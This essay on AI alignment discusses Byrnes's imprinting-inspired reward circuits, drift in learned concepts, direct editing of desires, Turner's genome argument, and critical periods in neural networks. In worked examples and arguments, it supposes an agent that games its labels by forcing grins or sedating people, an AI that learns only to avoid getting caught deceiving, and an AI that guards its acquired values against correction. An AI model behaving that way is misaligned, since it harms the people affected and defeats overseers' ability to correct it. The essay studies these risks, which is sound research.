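After early training, the agent prefers to help. Suppose the labels continue and it sees a forced grin. The output is 0.6 but the label is 1.2, so the smile weight rises. The wellbeing weight stays the same because its input is zero. The next person who is well and smiling then produces an output slightly above 1, and the correction lowers both weights. After many examples of each kind, the wellbeing weight reaches 0 and the smile weight reaches 1, the only values that fit both kinds, so the agent now prefers to force grins.

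Suppose instead that the labels stop after early training, so both weights stay at 0.5. As the world-model keeps learning, it develops a better representation of wellbeing elsewhere in the model, while the predictor's first input gradually comes to represent calm. The agent now prefers to sedate people, although neither weight has changed. Turning the labels back on would not restore the original preference, because they would again train the predictor to respond only to smiles.

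A real world-model would have far more than two features, so a change in any one would usually matter less. But the extra features would also give the agent more ways to satisfy the labels without doing what the programmer wanted.

The example also made the optimistic assumption that the predictor learned to value wellbeing at all. If the wellbeing input had been only half as active as the smile input, the same training would have produced weights of 0.4 and 0.8, and wellbeing would have supplied only a fifth of the output. Byrnes has a similar worry about honesty. He expects an AI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people visibly react when they catch someone. A short period of learning, like the one for imprinting, would then preserve the wrong lesson, which is why he thinks simply stopping all updates after a fixed time would not work.

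A capable AI might also avoid experiences that would change what it wants, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted. An imprinted chick keeps away from objects that might have changed its preference, though presumably without planning to protect that preference. In an AI, this behaviour could preserve good desires, but it could also prevent bad ones from being corrected. It would also make the AI harder to predict, since the desires it kept would depend on which ones it happened to acquire first.

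Byrnes has not solved the dilemma. He notes that it would exist even if nobody could build such an AI, because human values also have to cope with new technology and ideas. If he has to choose, he mostly favours letting the updates continue, as they do in people, and relying on the AI's foresight to preserve the values it considers important. He would also start with an AI that studies problems and advises people, which would delay some of the changes that a more independent AI might cause. But he accepts that hard thinking about philosophy could transform an AI's concepts even if the AI never acted on the world.

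Relying on an AI's foresight is risky because the AI would use it to serve whatever values it already had. An AI that had learned to value smiles would have reason to preserve that value too.

### Does MOMMY have to keep learning?

In the MOMMY circuit, all updates stop when the critical period ends. A reader of *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* objected that a few hours are too short to learn everything useful about a mother. A gosling that knew its mother by sight could later learn her voice and smell, because it would encounter them whenever it saw her. The reader also pointed out that a parent stays attached to a child whose appearance changes greatly. Above all, the rest of the gosling's brain keeps learning, so a predictor that never changed would gradually stop recognizing the patterns it had learned. The reader thought this would matter even more in an AI that learned quickly.

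Byrnes agreed this could be a problem, though he thought brains might be less prone to it than artificial networks. Once the original detector stops supplying labels, it is difficult to find another reliable source of them. He considered letting the predictor train itself. Whenever it was more than 95% confident that it was seeing MOMMY, it would update as if it were 100% confident. This might help it keep recognizing the right goose as her representation changed. But if a patch of reeds ever passed the threshold, the gosling would become more certain that the reeds were its mother, and nothing would correct the error. Byrnes suggested that the mechanism might instead switch off in adolescence, when a preference for familiar geese could take over.

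Updates might be necessary even if a mother goose never changed, because the gosling's brain might come to represent her with different neurons. Another reader doubted the need for updates because a mother goose looks much the same throughout her life, but that reason applies only to changes in her appearance.

The chick experiments favour continued learning. Longer exposure lets chicks pick up finer detail, and chicks that have already imprinted can learn a second object days later. The experiments do not show what provides the label for this learning. A hen that stays with her chicks continues to stimulate their innate detector, so they may not need to rely on their own earlier judgements. An AI could have the same advantage if people stayed around it and their presence was a good enough label.

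### Learning only when a person is present

Byrnes's 2025 essay describes a middle course in which the predictor keeps working all the time but learns only in certain situations. He thinks human compassion works partly like this. In simplified form, the rule is:

change in a connection = learning rate × error × activity of its input × *P*

*P* is 1 when innate detectors find a person in what the agent sees, hears or touches, and 0 otherwise. A gosling whose mother has walked behind a bush shows why *P* is included. The gosling may still be thinking of her, but its tectum detects nothing like a mother. If this counted as a label of 0, MOMMY would learn not to respond to thoughts of an absent mother. Because *P* is 0, MOMMY learns nothing from her absence and can keep responding to those thoughts.

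Byrnes illustrates the human version with a thought experiment about Omega, an all-powerful being. On the first day, Omega offers to protect 100,000 people from HIV if Byrnes will let a speck of dust irritate the eye of an alien too far away to ever affect him, and Byrnes accepts. The offers get worse until, on day 10, he can destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, even though nobody would ever know.

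Byrnes compares this with an AI whose rewards depend only on its visible behaviour. If it breaks a small rule without getting caught and benefits, it learns that undetected rule-breaking is rewarded, and may go on to break more important rules. Byrnes would incur a penalty that such an AI would not, because just thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant to him. The compassion he learned from people who were present stayed with him when they were away.

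One reader suspected that at least 1% to 5% of people would keep pressing the button, and argued that fear of punishment and the need to trade with others do more than compassion to make people behave well. Another pointed out that for most of history, people tolerated slavery while seeing its effects every day. Byrnes largely accepts these points. He uses human kindness to show that an agent can care without being watched, not that most people always do.

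Like the MOMMY circuit, the rule needs labels for a low output. The predictor would have to learn from some scenes without people, and would need a way to distinguish those from scenes in which the agent was thinking about someone absent. The rule also would not have prevented the forced grins in the numerical example, because the person was present each time.

In 2026 Byrnes corrected his interpretation of the Omega story. He had come to associate pausing updates with kindness in general, and no longer thinks this is useful. The important feature of the story is that the reward depends on the right thing, Byrnes's belief about whether the aliens are happy. Pausing updates does not make an agent kind, and by itself it tends to produce phobias and excessive caution. Someone with a strong fear of spiders may meet thousands of harmless ones without the fear fading, because the fear seems to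 confirm that each spider was dangerous.

An engineer drawing on imprinting might overlook that a sensitive period can protect a bad target from later interference just as well as it protects a good one.

### Writing a desire directly onto a concept

In 2023 Byrnes proposed an approach that doesn't need the detector. The AI would first learn about the world. The programmer would then search its network for a concept such as "human flourishing" and edit the part that evaluates plans so that it rates anything involving the concept as very desirable. Byrnes compared the result to a person who suddenly loves the moon after hearing an idol praise it. The programmer would also have to keep the new desire from fading and other desires from becoming as strong.

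John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had suggested something similar in 2022. If an AI contains a general process that searches for ways to reach a goal, researchers could find that process and point it at a different goal. Wentworth expected such a search process to emerge during training, with beliefs and desires mixed in one learned structure. Byrnes expects programmers to build beliefs and desires separately, which would make the desires easier to edit. One critic replied to Wentworth that future systems might not contain a search process that anyone could redirect. The critic also preferred methods that would still be somewhat useful if researchers could read only parts of a network.

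Finding the right concept would be hard. Neurons that become active when a character in a video says "human flourishing" might represent flourishing itself, the phrase, or people in videos saying the phrase. Timing would also matter, because the AI would have to understand the concept before it became able to resist being given the drive.

In the numerical example, direct insertion means setting the wellbeing weight to 1 and the smile weight to 0 by hand. The agent then scores helping at 1 and sedating at 0, which avoids the detector's mistake. But if the first input later shifts to represent calm, helping scores 0.4 and sedating scores 1. Direct insertion removes the errors of a crude label but leaves the agent more exposed to changes in the concept.

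Byrnes has become more pessimistic about direct insertion since 2023 for this reason. He also thinks people underestimate the problem because they consult their own feelings when they consider whether a strange future would count as human flourishing. This makes the concept seem to adapt well to new situations. An AI without similar feelings would have only its learned associations.

A reader replied that models such as Claude Opus already reason sensibly about unusual moral cases, using intuitions acquired from human writing and later training. Byrnes agreed that current language models were "basically fine", which he attributed mainly to their imitation of human data. He expects later systems to depend less on imitation and more on rewards. He also doubts that science-fiction scenarios are a real test, because the internet is full of people's reactions to science fiction. The reader's example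 is still evidence that an AI can acquire useful moral concepts without human-like innate detectors. The dispute is about whether those concepts would survive much greater changes.

Byrnes's 2026 notes combine the two approaches. An AI could learn about emotions by watching people, and programmers could then find and label its concepts of those emotions and use them in a reward based on human social instincts. He leans towards this over giving the AI human-like emotions of its own, but recognises that it brings back the updating dilemma, because the programmers would have to decide whether to keep relabelling the concepts as they changed.

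### Can the genome reach a learned concept?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that evolution could not have used direct insertion. Before training, a programmer cannot write code that will find an AI's concept of a tree, because nobody knows where or how the network will store it. The genome has the same problem with a person's concept of death, so Turner concluded that it probably cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid. He thought the same was true of thoughts about cheating on a partner, being cheated by a stranger, or having higher or lower status than someone else.

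Turner argues against the idea that the genome relies on a concept forming in roughly the same place in every brain. People blind from birth use their brains very differently from sighted people, so their concept of a person probably forms in a different place. If caring about others depended on a circuit that took its input from a fixed place, blind people would lack some of that care, but they do not.

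Turner accepts that the genome can connect innate circuits to the senses. Nerve cells in the eye are in predictable places, so the genome could wire them to a detector for cute faces that triggers a reward. In his account, the genome supplies fairly simple rewards and a general plan for learning, and more complicated values develop from these through experience.

This argument allows for the kind of circuit that Byrnes describes, because the concept MOMMY starts from what the gosling sees. Imprinting is good evidence that an animal can develop a strong drive towards an individual that its genome could not have described. It does not show that evolution could do the same for death, which has no obvious visual cue comparable to a hen's face.

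One critic of Turner suggested that the genome could store compressed examples of a concept and, once the brain had developed, connect a circuit to the neurons that responded to them most strongly. Turner thought this possible but unlikely. Imprinting achieves something similar with less genetic information, because the hen supplies the examples and the genome only has to help the chick notice them.

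A later review of Turner's essay raised a different objection, that some brain circuits are much older than the cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting the bodily signals they produce. Thoughts of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon therefore set off an old fear response without the genome having to specify where those thoughts are represented. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked how anyone knew that it gave the genome access to abstract concepts. The objection is persuasive for concepts closely tied to fear, hunger or pain, but less so for concepts with no consistent effect on the body.

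Turner first gave about a 4% chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and then lowered it to 3%. He lowered it partly because of the zoologist Daniel Lehrman's criticism of Lorenz in the 1950s. Lehrman cited evidence that a chick's pecking, which Lorenz had considered innate, develops from movements the embryo makes in the egg. Turner took this as a warning against calling a behaviour innate and looking no further. Embryonic movement does not explain every early preference, however, since chicks whose movements were blocked in the egg still preferred biological motion after hatching.

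In 2024 Turner raised his estimate to 30%, after researchers had developed gradient routing, a method for making a network store certain kinds of learning in chosen parts of itself. If the genome can do something similar, it may be able to specify roughly where to find a concept after all. A programmer could also use the method to give a predictor a more dependable input, though this would not stop the concept from changing.

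### Critical periods in artificial networks

Artificial networks can have critical periods that nobody programmed. In 2019 Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto reported an experiment modelled on cataracts in early life. They trained a network to recognise objects in small pictures, but blurred the pictures for the first part of training. The network recovered fully if the blur ended early, but if it lasted too long, the network remained worse than normal even after much more training with clear pictures. With the longest blurring, its final error rate rose from about 6% to 18%.

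Turning the pictures upside down for the same period had no lasting effect. The network could apparently adapt its early visual features to upright pictures, but could not easily replace features it had developed for blurred ones. Achille and colleagues also measured how strongly the network's output depended on its connections. This dependence rose quickly at the start of training and then fell, and blurring harmed the network most around the time of the rise.

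Michael Kleinman, Achille and Soatto later found critical periods in much simpler networks, with several layers that only add and multiply their inputs. Two sources of information competed in these networks, and a source that got ahead early could keep the other from gaining influence. This resembles the competition in Bateson and Horn's model of imprinting and supports the idea that learning can help close a sensitive period without a clock.

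The resemblance to imprinting is otherwise limited. The blurred pictures damaged the network's general ability to see, much as a cataract does in a young animal, while a chick that imprints on a box has learned normally from an unusual object. Chicks also seem to have an internal clock that runs even in darkness. In Achille and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, random noise did the network less lasting harm than blurred pictures did, presumably because the noise gave it little to learn.

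A related problem is that networks can get worse at learning new tasks after learning many others. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and others trained networks on a long series of tasks, each to distinguish two kinds of picture. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a single-layer network's. Continually resetting a few rarely used units prevented most of the decline. Chicks differ here too, at least in their first week, because imprinting on one object helps them learn another later.

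The critical periods in Justin Wood's artificial chicks and in Byrnes's MOMMY circuit share little with a real chick's sensitive period beyond the lasting influence of early learning. In both, a designer decides when learning stops, and the agent's experience can't change that. Unplanned critical periods may be a bigger problem for someone building an agent. A programmer can change when MOMMY stops learning, but if early experience has left the agent with poor visual features, later labels may not be enough to teach it what a person looks like.
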